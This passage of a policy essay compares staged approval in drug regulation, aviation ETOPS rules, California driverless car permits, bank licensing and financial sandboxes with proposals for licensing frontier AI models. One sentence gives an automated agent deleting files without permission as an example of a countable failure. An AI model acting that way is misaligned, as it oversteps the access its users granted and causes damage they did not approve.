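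Many confirming trials also fail to show a benefit in survival or quality of life, the outcomes patients care about most. In JAMA in 2024, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. By 2023 the FDA had converted 63% to regular approval and companies had withdrawn 22%, but only 43% had shown such a benefit. The FDA had based some of the conversions on another surrogate measure.

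### Makena

Makena, a hormone injection to prevent premature birth, shows how selling a drug early can undermine the later trial. The FDA approved it in February 2011 for women who had already had one premature baby. In a trial of 463 women, about 37% of those who took the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those who took a placebo. The FDA treated this difference as a sign that the drug would also make babies healthier, and required a larger trial to check.

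That trial had started recruiting in 2009, but once Makena was on sale, American doctors saw it as standard care and few of their patients wanted to risk getting a placebo. About three quarters of the 1,700 or so participants came from other countries, and the results did not arrive until 2019. About 11% of women in both the Makena and placebo groups gave birth before 35 weeks, and the babies in the Makena group were no healthier.

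The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing approval in October 2020. The company contested the proposal, the agency held a hearing two years later, and the drug lost its approval in April 2023. It had been on sale for 12 years, four of them after the confirming trial failed. The company argued that the two trials had enrolled different kinds of women, so the drug might still help those at highest risk. Early sale had made this argument harder to settle because it kept many American patients, the group the second trial was meant to inform, from enrolling.

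A law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA require a confirming trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. The law also requires companies to report progress every six months and gives the agency a quicker procedure for withdrawing approval. In draft guidance in January 2025, the FDA said it would generally consider a trial under way if the trial had a realistic completion date, adequate plans to meet that date and some patients enrolled.

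This would help with trials that never start, but it wouldn't have solved the problem with Makena, whose trial was already recruiting when the drug was approved. A stricter rule would require the trial to have enrolled most of its patients, including the control group, before sales begin. Patients would then wait longer for drugs that work, which is the delay that accelerated approval is meant to avoid.

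### What the FDA changed in 2025 and 2026

The FDA has recently made several parts of the sequence faster or less demanding without changing its basic order. In April 2025 it announced a plan to phase out much animal testing, starting with antibody drugs. In June 2025 it created a voucher meant to cut the review of selected drugs to one or two months. In February 2026 the agency's leaders said they would normally ask for one main trial plus supporting evidence, instead of two main trials. The law had allowed this since 1997, so only the agency's usual practice changed.

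A further proposal, from November 2025, covers treatments designed for individual patients, such as gene editing that corrects one child's mutation. Each patient gets a slightly different product, so a large randomised trial is impossible. If several patients in a row do well, the developer could seek approval for the general method, even though the approval system was built around fixed compounds.

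The agency's leadership has changed since these announcements. In July 2026, BioPharma Dive's *5 FDA decisions to watch in the third quarter of 2026* (2026) treated how flexible the new leaders would be as an open question that upcoming decisions could help answer.

### Whether AI has matching checkpoints

Salvador argues that frontier AI already has a development process with natural places for a regulator to step in. His scheme borrows mainly from the certification of aircraft designs but also from drug trials. It would apply to any model that its developer plans to train with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold no model had reached when he wrote. The scheme would divide development into five phases.

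1. In the ideation phase, the developer discusses its plans with the regulator and reports how much computing it will use.
2. Before training, the developer describes the model, its data and its security, and predicts the model's abilities at various points in training. It can't start until the regulator grants a training authorisation.
3. During training, the developer tests saved versions of the model against those predictions. If the model is far more capable than expected, the regulator can order a pause. Meanwhile, the two sides agree on a list of safety requirements and on an experiment for each one.
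4. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator repeats a sample of them. Approval comes with a document that sets out where and how the developer may deploy the model.
5. After deployment, inspections, incident reports and regular tests continue, and the regulator can suspend or revoke its approval.

The third phase has no real equivalent in drug regulation. A developer can test a part-trained model and compare the results with a forecast, but a drug company can't predict how toxic a compound will be when the compound is one third finished. Planning the final tests during training would also save months.

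But Salvador's checkpoints follow the steps of production, and nearly all the evidence for approval comes from the laboratory. No one outside the company has to use the model before the regulator approves its deployment. The regulator could stage the release by approving a narrow use first and a wider one later, and Salvador does allow a developer to narrow the planned deployment if the model fails a requirement. He doesn't require a small release first, though, so the scheme lacks the part of drug regulation that Marcus and others wanted to copy, in which a few people try the product before many do.

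Carpenter and Ezell are more doubtful about applying the drug approval model to AI at all. They argue that approval regulation works for drugs because the regulator can identify the product and its maker, see that testing is taking place, and measure risks that specialists already understand. They question whether AI meets these conditions, on three main grounds.

Because the software around an AI model can change what it does, a regulator can't pool reports from different businesses as easily as the FDA pools the experience of thousands of patients. It is also unclear whether a model with nearly the same design and data as an old one should count as new. Salvador proposes certifying the model itself, leaving out the products that others build on it, and repeating a representative sample of the tests when the model changes. That gives the regulator something definite to certify, but it ignores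 much of what determines how people use the model.

**Deep uncertainty.** Drug regulators can't foresee every side effect, but they know to look at the liver and the heart, and they have statistics on how often drugs damage them. For AI, Carpenter and Ezell think people may be unable to assign probabilities to some harms or even to imagine others. They compare adversarial testing of AI models to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. Salvador largely concedes this point. He grades the obstacles to his scheme by how much further work they need, and his most serious category includes both writing a complete list of safety requirements and proving that a model meets them.

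A phase 1 drug trial has few participants, and nearly all the danger falls on them, with their consent. If a model could help somebody release a pathogen or write self-spreading malicious software, giving it to 50 people could endanger millions who never agreed to the risk. Some medical products also carry a risk of infection, but Carpenter and Ezell say that specialists often know many of the warning signs. For AI harms of this kind, a small first release can't replace laboratory tests and secure storage. This supports Salvador's gate before training, because a thief could steal and use a trained model even if it were never released, while a failed drug usually stays unused.

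Neither side claims regulators could set up a working system immediately. Carpenter and Ezell expect that lighter rules, such as registration and reporting, could produce the knowledge needed for stricter ones, much as drug regulation matured over most of a century. They admit that the weakness of this gradual approach is that the worst AI harms might be impossible to recover from. Salvador's more detailed plan is useful mainly because it shows which parts are already feasible. A regulator could now require forecasts and tests during training, but it couldn't yet specify tests that would justify as much confidence as a successful phase 3 trial.

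### Trials for a product that keeps changing

Salvador assumed that developers would release a new generation of models every one to two years. Many now update their models every few weeks, so a regulator that wanted something like clinical trials would need substitutes for the parts of a trial that require time and an unchanging product.

Randomisation is the easiest part of a drug trial to keep. A developer that hosts its model can assign some accounts to the new version and others to the old one, as online companies routinely do when testing a new page design. The accounts on the old version serve as the control group for testing whether the new one is worse. This works well for faults that show up quickly among users. For harms that spread between people, the developer would have to randomise whole schools or towns, because pupils without the model could otherwise be affected by classmates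 who have it.

The number of uses such a trial needs depends on how small a difference it has to detect. If the old version's incident rate is p₁ and the new version's is p₂, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm needs roughly 6.2 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)² uses of each version. If the old version causes one incident in 100,000 uses, detecting a doubling takes about 1.9 million uses of each version, and detecting a 10% increase takes about 130 million. At 100,000 uses a day per version, the first trial would last 19 days and the second more than three and a half years. As with the earlier calculations, uses by the same customer aren't independent, so real trials would need more uses.

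A trial that fits between two updates can therefore catch a large deterioration but not a small one, and small ones add up. If each version passes with an incident rate 10% higher than the last, the rate will have nearly doubled after seven updates. Drug researchers face the same problem when they compare each new treatment only with the previous one. For AI, the remedy would be to keep one older version running and compare every new version with it.

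A drug remains the same compound throughout its trials, and it is harder to find an equivalent for AI models. The strictest rule would send the developer back to the first stage after any change to the model. But early use is supposed to reveal faults, and this rule would penalise developers for fixing them. Salvador's partial retesting is more practical, though somebody has to decide which changes are large enough to need it.

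The FDA already has a tool for this in its regulation of medical devices. Since 2022 the law has let device makers, including makers of AI software that reads scans, submit a plan for future changes with their application. The plan lists the expected changes, the tests for each one and the results that would be acceptable. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, but anything outside the plan needs a fresh review. This works best for a product with a narrow purpose. A developer can say in advance how it will check whether updated scan-reading software still finds tumours, but an update to a general-purpose model may change thousands of abilities at once, including some that nobody has thought to test.

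Regulators would probably rely on surrogates here too. Safety test scores are quick to obtain, and a regulator might approve a model based on them while the developer studied real use, much as the FDA does with accelerated approval. The Makena case suggests that the developer should recruit both the users and the control group before the release, because it is hard to find schools or offices willing to go without a model once it is generally available.

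## Passing on operating experience: aircraft and driverless cars

Some regulators let a product move forward based on its performance in ordinary use. Aviation regulators have done this for decades when approving aircraft for flights far from land. California similarly requires driverless cars to cover a set number of miles with a test driver and then again without one.

### From test flights to airline service

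A new airliner first flies under an experimental certificate, which doesn't let the manufacturer carry paying passengers. Once the manufacturer shows that the design meets the safety standards, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate. A production certificate then lets the manufacturer build copies, and each copy needs its own airworthiness certificate confirming that it matches the design and is safe to fly. Finally, an airline needs the FAA's approval for the kind of flights it plans to make.

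Test flights provide little direct evidence about rare failures. US rules require at least 300 hours of reliability flying before certification if the aircraft has a new type of turbine engine. By the 3/n rule, 300 hours without a failure shows only that failures happen less often than about once every 100 hours. The rest of the FAA's confidence has to come from engineering analysis, ground tests and experience with similar designs.

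### How far a twin-engine airliner may fly from an airport

An airliner with two engines can fly on one, but it has to reach an airport before that one fails too. US rules therefore keep twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, at their speed on one engine, unless the FAA authorises more. Without that authorisation, they can't fly many direct routes across oceans.

As engines became more reliable, airlines pressed for longer limits. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) recounts how the agency granted them in steps. It allowed 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977. In June 1985 it explained how airlines could qualify for 120 minutes, which opened routes from the United States to Europe, and in December 1988 it did the same for 180 minutes.

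Both longer limits depended on the separate records of the aircraft and the airline. Each combination of aircraft and engine normally needed 250,000 engine-hours in service, equivalent to 125,000 flight hours for a twin-engine aircraft. The maximum rate of in-flight engine shutdowns was about 0.05 per 1,000 engine-hours for 120 minutes and 0.02 for 180 minutes. A combination that met only the 120-minute standard needed a list of repairs and changes that would bring its rate down to 0.02, and it could move up to 180 minutes after a year at 120. The airline needed 12 months of experience with the combination before flying at 120 minutes, and another 12 months at 120 before flying at 180. The FAA could shorten these periods or accept equivalent experience.

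The FAA feared losing both engines but counted single shutdowns, and a simplified calculation shows why. Suppose each engine shuts down r times per hour, independently of the other. On an eight-hour flight, the chance that one of the two stops is about 16r, and the chance that the other then stops during a diversion of t hours is about tr. The chance of losing both is therefore about 16tr². At the looser rate and 120 minutes, this is about one flight in 12 million. At the stricter rate and 180 minutes, it is about one in 52 million, so the risk is lower despite the longer diversion.

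Confirming a risk that small by waiting for accidents would have taken about 156 million flights without one, or more than 400 years at 1,000 flights a day. Shutdowns of a single engine are barely common enough to count. At the stricter rate, 250,000 engine-hours should produce five, but a fleet with exactly five could still have a true rate more than twice the target. The calculation also fails if one cause can stop both engines, such as a mechanic making the same mistake on each. The FAA therefore requires special procedures when an airline does the same maintenance on both.

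The FAA continues to monitor the engine shutdown rate across the world's fleet after granting approval. If the rate rises above the target, the FAA asks the manufacturers what they are doing about it, and it can withdraw the approval. Twin-engine flights under these rules grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004, while the shutdown rate fell by more than half. Engines would probably have improved anyway, since shutdowns cost airlines money, but the longer routes didn't lead to the surge in engine failures that would have discredited the policy.

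A good safety record is evidence only about the conditions in which airlines have flown. In 2007 the FAA extended parts of the rule to passenger aircraft with three or four engines when they fly more than 180 minutes from an airport. Operators objected that 35 years of safe flying made this unnecessary. The FAA replied that airlines were flying over more remote regions, including the Arctic, while the US military had abandoned diversion airports such as Adak and Wake Island. Aircraft also divert for reasons that an engine shutdown rate doesn't measure, such as loss of cabin pressure. Boeing counted 73 such losses at cruising altitude between 1980 and 2000, 33 of them on aircraft with more than two engines.

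### How the Boeing 777 skipped the wait

The 1988 guidance was awkward for a new aircraft designed to cross oceans. Even a fleet of 50 twin-engine aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, would need about eight months to accumulate 250,000 engine-hours, and a new type starts with far fewer than 50. Airlines would have had to buy a long-range aircraft and use it on other routes first.

For the Boeing 777, the FAA introduced a method called "early ETOPS", which replaced service experience with additional design work and tests. Boeing had to show that the 777 was free of the design flaws that had caused trouble on earlier aircraft. It also had to test the aircraft and its engines on the ground and in flight, try out the maintenance procedures, and run a system for reporting and fixing problems both before and after the 777 began carrying passengers. The aircraft entered airline service in June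 1995 with 180-minute ETOPS approval.

Today's rule, in the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, keeps both methods for twin-engine aircraft and adds a mixture of the two.

| Method | Engine-hours in service first | Shutdown rate | Flight tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service experience | 250,000, though the FAA can accept fewer | The fleet must have achieved the target over 12 months, or the manufacturer must add changes that would achieve it | A test of a diversion with one engine off and other serious failures |
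| Combined | 15,000 | The manufacturer must design for the target | The same test as for service experience |
| Early ETOPS | None | The manufacturer must design for the target | A full programme of long flights and diversions |

The targets are still 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours for 120-minute ETOPS, 0.02 for 180-minute ETOPS, and 0.01 beyond 180 minutes. Early ETOPS does not have the looser 120-minute target, so the target for a design without an operating record is 0.02 from the start.

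The early ETOPS tests are meant to compress years of wear into months. If the aircraft relies on its auxiliary power unit, a small extra engine that supplies electricity, the manufacturer must run one through the equivalent of 3,000 flights and then take it apart to look for damage. The test aircraft must make diversions of the maximum length with one engine off, and repeatedly stand in humid weather before long flights at altitude. Its failures must be no more frequent or serious than the FAA would expect from aircraft it has already approved.

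### When tests can replace a stage

Tests could replace operating experience for the 777 partly because manufacturers already knew a lot about how engines fail. The rule requires a manufacturer to review the relevant problems on its earlier aircraft and explain how the new design prevents each one. The manufacturer must also include any problems it can find out about with similar equipment on other companies' aircraft. A manufacturer with no history, or with an unfamiliar technology, has a much shorter list to work from. The rule also requires separate tests of any technology that is new to the company.

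The tests also have to reproduce what happens in service. Engineers can do this for heat, vibration and thousands of starts and stops, because an engine wears in much the same way on a test stand as on a wing. Anything that depends on people finding new ways to use the product is harder to reproduce. This is a problem for proposals, such as Anthropic's, to test AI the way regulators test aircraft, because AI models, unlike engines, face users who are trying to make them fail.

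The FAA also knew from older aircraft how often approved engines shut down, so it could judge whether a test result was good enough. It kept counting shutdowns after approval, so it could still act if the tests turned out to be wrong. Early ETOPS removed the waiting stage but kept this monitoring, which is much of the reason the FAA could accept the risk.

An AI regulator could probably meet some of these conditions for narrow, familiar faults. If earlier models revealed private data in response to known kinds of request, a developer can test a new model on the same requests and compare the results. The developer can't make this comparison for the effects of an ability that no earlier model had.

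### California's sequence for driverless cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues three main permits, for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment, which includes commercial service and sales to the public. Crowell & Moring's *Californian Autonomous Vehicles Get A Revised Regulatory Load* (2025) reports that the DMV proposed a major revision of its rules on April 25, 2025. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the adopted rules on April 28, 2026. Companies must now start with a test driver, move on to driverless testing and only then apply for deployment. Cars and other light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase, and heavy trucks 500,000.

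The California DMV's detailed rule, *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, requires companies to drive these miles throughout the conditions in which they intend to operate. A vehicle that will always need a person in the driver's seat can skip the driverless phase. Trucks can do most of their miles in other states, but at least 100,000 in each phase must be in California.

These distances are long enough to catch a car that frequently gets into trouble, but they provide almost no evidence about the risk of death. Under the 3/n rule, driving 50,000 miles without a crash shows only that crashes happen less than about once in 17,000 miles. American drivers are involved in roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a company would need about 250 million miles without a death to show that its cars were at least as safe in that respect. Fifty cars driving 100 miles a day would cover the required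 50,000 miles in ten days.

The DMV therefore requires, in addition to miles driven, a safety case covering the vehicle's software, hardware, cybersecurity and operation, and it can bring in outside experts to review it. An application for driverless service must also include the previous year's collision reports, hard-braking events and cases in which a vehicle got stuck. The DMV must be satisfied that the system doesn't pose an "unreasonable risk". *California’s New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), by the law firm Covington, points out that the rules don't define this term. After deployment, companies must keep reporting collisions, system failures, immobilised vehicles and miles driven.

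Seven kinds of change require an amended permit, including entering a new area, using a new type of road, operating at new hours, switching to a different vehicle model and raising the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. Before making such a change, the company must update its safety case and drive another 25,000 test miles, or 250,000 for heavy trucks.

An ordinary software update isn't on the list. A company can replace much of the code that drives the car without repeating any miles, as long as the car operates in the same places and conditions. This lets companies repair faults quickly, and the rules require them to provide updates at least once a year or whenever needed for safety. But an update could also introduce a fault on streets where the old software drove well.

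Companies that want to carry paying passengers need separate permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which has its own pilot and deployment programmes for service with and without a driver. The January draft of California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lets members of the public ride in test vehicles only if the company receives no payment. The 2026 revision did not change the CPUC's requirements. Covington reports that the California Teamsters, a union, have promised to challenge the DMV's own rules in court, so those rules may still change.

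### The Cruise collision

Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors (GM), had passed through all these stages under the earlier rules, which set no minimum mileage. On August 10, 2023, the CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) approved an expansion of Cruise's driverless passenger service. San Francisco had asked the commission to set safety requirements before allowing driverless services to expand there, according to the city's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023).

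At about 9:30 p.m. on October 2, a car with a human driver hit a woman on a crossing in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her before it stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, and Cruise later said the system had mistaken the impact for a side collision. The car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. She was seriously injured.

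Cruise met the DMV and the California Highway Patrol the next day. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video Cruise showed ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from the company mentioned that it had moved again. The DMV found out about the second movement from another government agency and received the full video on October 13. CalMatters (2023) reported that Cruise insisted it had shown the whole video at the meeting, but that the Highway Patrol supported the DMV's account.

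Cruise later admitted to giving federal officials a false report. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes a video call with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) on the morning after the collision. Cruise employees left the dragging out of their spoken summary. They tried to play a video that showed it, but technical problems kept that part from playing. Cruise sent NHTSA the video that afternoon, but left the dragging out of the written report it filed the same day and out of another report ten days after the collision. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) notes that Cruise did mention the dragging in its 30-day report, and that the law firm Cruise hired to investigate its conduct wrote at length about Cruise's internal discussions but said nothing about GM's.

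On October 24 the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing because the cars were, it said, not safe for public use and the company had misrepresented safety information. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date. Cruise then stopped operating its driverless cars across the country and, a month after the collision, recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, according to Newsday.

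The fines came later and were small. Claims Journal (2024) reported that Cruise paid the CPUC $112,500, the maximum of $7,500 a day for the 15 days it withheld information. Cruise had first offered $75,000, and the CPUC had asked why it shouldn't pay more. Chapman (2024) reported in *GM’s Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash* that Cruise agreed in September 2024 to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for failing to report the crash fully. That November, Cruise agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine and three years of supervision in return for a deferred prosecution.

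On December 10, 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work, citing the time and money needed to expand and growing competition. GM had invested more than $10 billion in Cruise since 2016, according to Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024). The suspension was only one reason for the closure, but it had delayed Cruise and given its competitors time to advance.

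### What sending a company back can do

The suspension took effect immediately but left Cruise with its permit for testing with a driver, so the DMV had in effect sent it back to the first stage. Cruise could ask for a hearing, which the DMV would have had to hold within 21 days, but the suspension would have stayed in force in the meantime. If the DMV had needed to win a court case first, the driverless cars would have stayed on the road during the case.

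It was also a far heavier penalty than the fines, which came to about $2.1 million, or 0.02% of GM's investment. A penalty that heavy should make companies careful about safety, but it also gives them a strong reason to hide accidents, because they could lose the business by reporting honestly. California now lets the DMV suspend a permit over misleading information in any submission, including routine data reports. That will deter companies only if they expect to get caught, and in the Cruise case the DMV needed another agency to tell it what was missing.

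Going back a stage may not reveal the fault either. A test driver would almost certainly have kept the car still after it hit someone, so supervised driving could easily have gone on for years without showing what the software would do by itself. The same could happen if an AI model's first users are experts who correct its mistakes before they cause harm. To learn from that stage, the developer would have to record every correction and work out what would have happened without it.

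A regulator may hesitate to suspend a company's operations entirely over a moderate problem. The 2026 rules let the DMV reduce a company's fleet, area or hours, or require test drivers in its cars again. The company can get the restriction lifted by submitting data showing that it has fixed the problem. An AI regulator could similarly lower a model's usage cap or block its riskiest uses without shutting down the whole service.

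### Experience with a model that soon disappears

An airliner can stay in service for decades, so airlines can wait a year for a better operating record. A popular AI model builds up a record much faster, but its developer may soon replace it.

Aviation rules separate the airline's record from the aircraft's, and an AI regulator could keep a similar record for organisations that use models. A hospital that had supervised earlier models well and reported their faults could get a new model sooner, even though that model had no record. This would shorten the early stage without removing it.

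A developer could also get partial credit for an earlier model's operating experience. The FAA accepts experience on another aircraft in place of some of the 250,000 hours, but the new aircraft must still supply a significant share. The combined method requires only 15,000 hours, 6% of the full amount, because it relies mostly on tests. Similarly, an AI developer could run thorough tests based on the faults of earlier models, followed by a short period of real use. Regulators would have to carefully assess how much the two models have in common, a question that also arose with the Boeing 737 MAX, a new version of an old design.

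California requires new test miles mainly when a company changes where or how its vehicles operate. A similar rule for AI would let a developer update a medical model freely within the hospitals already using it, but would require a new trial before the model reached patients at home. This is easier to enforce than a rule about how much a model has changed, because a regulator can see who is using the model. It works less well for a general-purpose model, which may gain a dangerous ability in an update while its users stay the same.

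An AI regulator would also need to count failures and measure use. Pilots know when an engine has stopped, and airlines know how many hours it has run. AI developers can count uses, but they would have to agree on what counts as a failure before anyone could set a limit like 0.02 per 1,000 hours. Some failures are fairly clear, such as an automated agent deleting files without permission. Bad advice is much harder to count, because the person who received it may never find out it was wrong.

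## Passing from limited to full business: banks, securities and sandboxes

When failures are hard to count, a regulator can still limit the damage they do. Britain and Australia have let new banks start with very few deposits, so that a bank that fails early can repay its customers. Sandboxes, in which firms try out financial products under a regulator's supervision, often limit the number of customers. American securities law instead controls when a company may talk about, offer and sell its shares.

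### Banks with a deposit cap

A new British bank can choose to begin with a stage called mobilisation. For up to 12 months, the Bank of England limits its total deposits to £50,000, less than half of what British deposit insurance covers for a single customer. The bank is already authorised and must meet the legal conditions for a licence, though its capital requirement is usually lower. Companies want this status because it helps them raise money, hire staff and sign contracts with suppliers.

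The regulators give each bank a list of work to finish, such as testing its computer systems and planning how it would close without failing. The bank must apply to leave the stage at least three months before its time runs out, so it has about nine months to do the work. If it doesn't finish, it may lose its authorisation. New banks often underestimate how long they need, especially for computer systems.

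Australia introduced a similar restricted licence in 2018. The version in the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority's *ADIs* (2021) let a restricted bank hold up to A$2 million of deposits in total and A$250,000 from any one customer. The stage normally lasted at most two years, partly to stop companies from keeping a restricted licence permanently. The bank also needed liquid assets at least equal to its insured deposits plus a reserve for the cost of closing, usually A$1 million. A bank at the deposit cap therefore usually needed at least A$3 million in liquid assets.

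During consultation, one respondent wanted a cap of A$5 million. Another complained that a bank couldn't test its market with A$2 million from staff, friends and family, who were normally the only people allowed to open new deposit accounts. APRA (2021) kept the A$2 million cap. It replied that the stage was for showing that a bank was ready to operate, not for testing the market, and that small deposits from people with a personal connection to the bank would be easier to return. The cap limited how much a failed bank would owe depositors, but it also meant that the stage revealed little about whether the bank could survive at full size.

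### Xinja

Xinja, an app-based Australian bank, showed how much a capped stage could leave untested. It received a restricted licence in December 2018 and a full one in September 2019 (Kane, *Bank relinquishes banking licence*). It then launched a savings account and planned to start lending in early 2020 (Euromoney, *Xinja’s Australian neobank dream comes to an end*).

iTnews' *Neobank Xinja hands back its banking licence* reported that Xinja's savings account quickly attracted more than A$300 million from 25,000 customers, and another A$100 million by March 2020. Within about six months of getting its full licence, Xinja held roughly 200 times the deposits the cap had allowed.

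A bank normally pays interest to savers out of what it earns from borrowers, but Xinja never launched a loan. On A$400 million of deposits, each percentage point of interest costs A$4 million a year. Xinja stopped taking new deposits in March 2020, while an A$433 million investment from the Middle East ran into delays.

On December 16, 2020, Xinja announced that it would return its customers' money and give up its licence. It still had 37,884 customers and more than A$252 million in deposits, according to APRA's *Xinja Bank return of deposits completed* (2021). It finished in January 2021 by transferring the last accounts to National Australia Bank, and APRA revoked the licence in February (APRA, 2021). No Australian bank had returned its deposits in this way before.

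The cap limited depositors' potential losses while it applied, but Xinja's main weakness became expensive only after the cap ended. The restricted stage couldn't have exposed a problem with lending at scale, because Xinja hadn't started lending.

### What Australia changed, and why it gave up

APRA's 2021 revision required a restricted bank to complete a limited launch of two products before it could get a full licence. One had to take deposits and the other had to earn income, as a loan does. The bank had to offer real products to real customers, though the sums could be small. Tests with dummy transactions didn't count. APRA set no minimum number of customers or dollar amount, because the products varied too much.

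The revision also covered what happened after a bank received its full licence. APRA could keep a limit on a new bank's deposits and remove it once the bank showed, among other things, that its loans and deposits were growing at a similar rate. APRA generally expected a full public launch within six months, and a bank that hadn't launched within 12 months could lose its licence.

These rules would have stopped Xinja from getting a full licence before it had made any loans. But a few loans don't show that a bank can safely lend hundreds of millions of dollars, or that investors will support it until it makes a profit. in1Bank got its full licence in May 2023, after the revision, and began returning deposits in January 2026. Those deposits totalled about A$15.9 million across more than 1,150 accounts, according to MPA's *APRA removes bank's licence following return of funds to customers*.

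By July 2025, APRA had granted seven restricted licences. Five of those companies had become full banks, and two of the five had since left the industry, according to APRA's *Improving the licensing framework for authorised deposit-taking institutions* (2025). Volt, the second to leave, had A$107 million in deposits when it announced its exit in 2022, according to FX News Group's *Australian regulator revokes Volt’s ADI licence*. Four of the 12 new banks that had never held a restricted licence had also left, but these numbers are far too small to show which route was better. Xinja, Volt and in1Bank all returned their deposits or moved them to other banks, so planning for failure seems to have worked better than trying to pick banks that would last.

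APRA concluded that the restricted licence hadn't made entry simpler. Companies spent a lot of capital while building their banks in phases, and had trouble raising more even after they got the licence or launched products. Nobody had applied for one in over four years. APRA decided to end the restricted route and give all applicants the same criteria and 12 months to meet them (APRA, *A more efficient and transparent bank licensing framework*, 2026). It released the final framework on November 10, 2026 (APRA, *Licensing for authorised deposit-taking institutions*).

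Britain has kept mobilisation, but it expects a bank to do most of its building before the capped stage, which makes that stage shorter and therefore cheaper. Like a restricted bank, an AI developer under a usage cap would pay for its staff and computers while earning very little. A large company could probably afford a few months of this more easily than a start-up with one product.

### Selling shares in the right order

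The US Securities Act of 1933 divides a public share offering into three periods. The company enters the second period by filing a registration statement, which describes its business, finances and risks, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It enters the third when the statement becomes effective.

| Period | What the company may say | What it may sell |
|---|---|---|
| Before filing | Ordinary business news, but generally no offers or publicity that prepares the market for the shares | Nothing |
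| Between filing and effectiveness | Spoken offers, meetings with investors and a preliminary prospectus | Nothing, though investors can say how many shares they might want |
| After effectiveness | Offers and further sales material, with a final prospectus available | The registered shares |

Congress and the SEC have loosened the rules for the first period. Since 2005, large established companies have had more freedom to make offers before filing. Smaller companies have been able to sound out big professional investors since 2012, and the SEC extended this to all companies in 2019. Congress and the SEC therefore let the investors they consider best able to judge an offer hear it first.

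A company can risk breaking the publicity rules by accident. Google's founders gave an interview to *Playboy* shortly before the company filed in 2004, and the magazine published it during the second period. Google dealt with the problem by adding the whole interview to its registration statement, which made the company legally responsible for the interview's accuracy.

By statute, a registration statement becomes effective 20 days after filing, and the company can then sell if the SEC has done nothing. An amendment normally restarts the 20 days. But companies going public almost always include a standard paragraph that postpones the effective date until the SEC acts. SEC staff usually send their first comments after about four weeks. The company revises the document, often several times, and then asks the SEC to declare it effective at a time that suits the sale.

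Companies give up the automatic date because the SEC can block or suspend a misleading registration, investors can sue over false statements, and companies want to set their price at the last moment. But the 20-day route still works. The travel software company Navan used it to go public during the US government shutdown in October 2025, when most SEC staff were on leave.

A waiting period that ends automatically can thus become almost a permission requirement without any change in the law. The same could happen to a short government preview of AI models if developers worried about what the government might do to them for releasing a model against its wishes.

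The SEC checks whether a company has disclosed what investors need to know, not whether its shares are a good investment. The delay gives investors time to read the disclosure. An AI rule could similarly require a developer to publish its test results and planned safeguards three weeks before release. Outside experts might spot a missing test or a weak argument in that time, but they wouldn't see the model in ordinary use.

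### Financial sandboxes

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened its sandbox in 2016. To get in, a company must show that its product is new, could benefit consumers and is ready for testing, and that the company needs the sandbox to test it. The FCA and the company then agree on the number of customers, the length of the test and the safeguards, such as compensation for customers who lose money. Tests have typically lasted up to six months. A company that needs a licence can get a restricted one for the test. Afterwards it reports its results and either applies to have the restrictions lifted or winds the product down.

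The FCA's 2017 review of the sandbox suggests that the agency turned away far more companies at the application stage than dropped out because of what they learned in testing. It accepted 50 of 146 applications in the first two rounds, and 41 of those companies went on to test. About 90% of the companies in the first round continued towards a wider launch after their tests.

Australia's securities regulator, ASIC, tried fixed limits instead. Under its 2016 scheme, an eligible company could test certain services for 12 months without a licence after notifying the agency. It could serve at most 100 retail customers, with no more than A$5 million at stake across all its customers. Fixed limits save the regulator from negotiating each test, but 100 customers may be enough to test a payment service and far too few to test insurance against a rare event.

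The main study of the British sandbox is *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), by Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues. They compared the money companies raised before and after entering the sandbox with the money similar companies raised outside it. Because companies entered in successive groups, they also used later entrants as a comparison for earlier ones. After entry, companies raised about 15% more capital than the comparison group, and their probability of raising any capital rose by about 50%. Sandbox companies were also more likely to survive and patented more.

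The effect on funding was larger for younger and smaller companies. This fits Cornelli and colleagues' explanation that entering the sandbox reassures investors who know little about a company and reduces uncertainty about regulation. The effect of entry is hard to separate from the FCA's skill at picking companies. Comparing early entrants with later ones helps, since the FCA chose both groups, but the agency may have admitted the most promising applicants first.

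The study doesn't measure how much money customers lost, how often they complained or whether the tests made products safer. Its funding results can't show whether a sandbox protects consumers, because a sandbox could help a company raise money while its customers do worse. To measure the effect on consumers, researchers would need to follow customers of sandbox companies and of similar companies outside the sandbox for several years after full launch.

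The Australian experience also suggests that official approval doesn't always attract investment. A restricted bank licence, like admission to a sandbox, was supposed to attract investors, but a bank needs far more capital than most sandbox companies.

### What a cap on an AI model would limit

A cap works best when each unit of use can do only a limited amount of damage. If each unit can cause at most h in losses and the cap allows N units, the total loss can't exceed h × N. For a bank deposit, h is the amount deposited. This limit holds even if every unit fails at once, so the regulator doesn't need to know how likely the bank is to fail or assume, as the 3/n rule does, that failures are independent.

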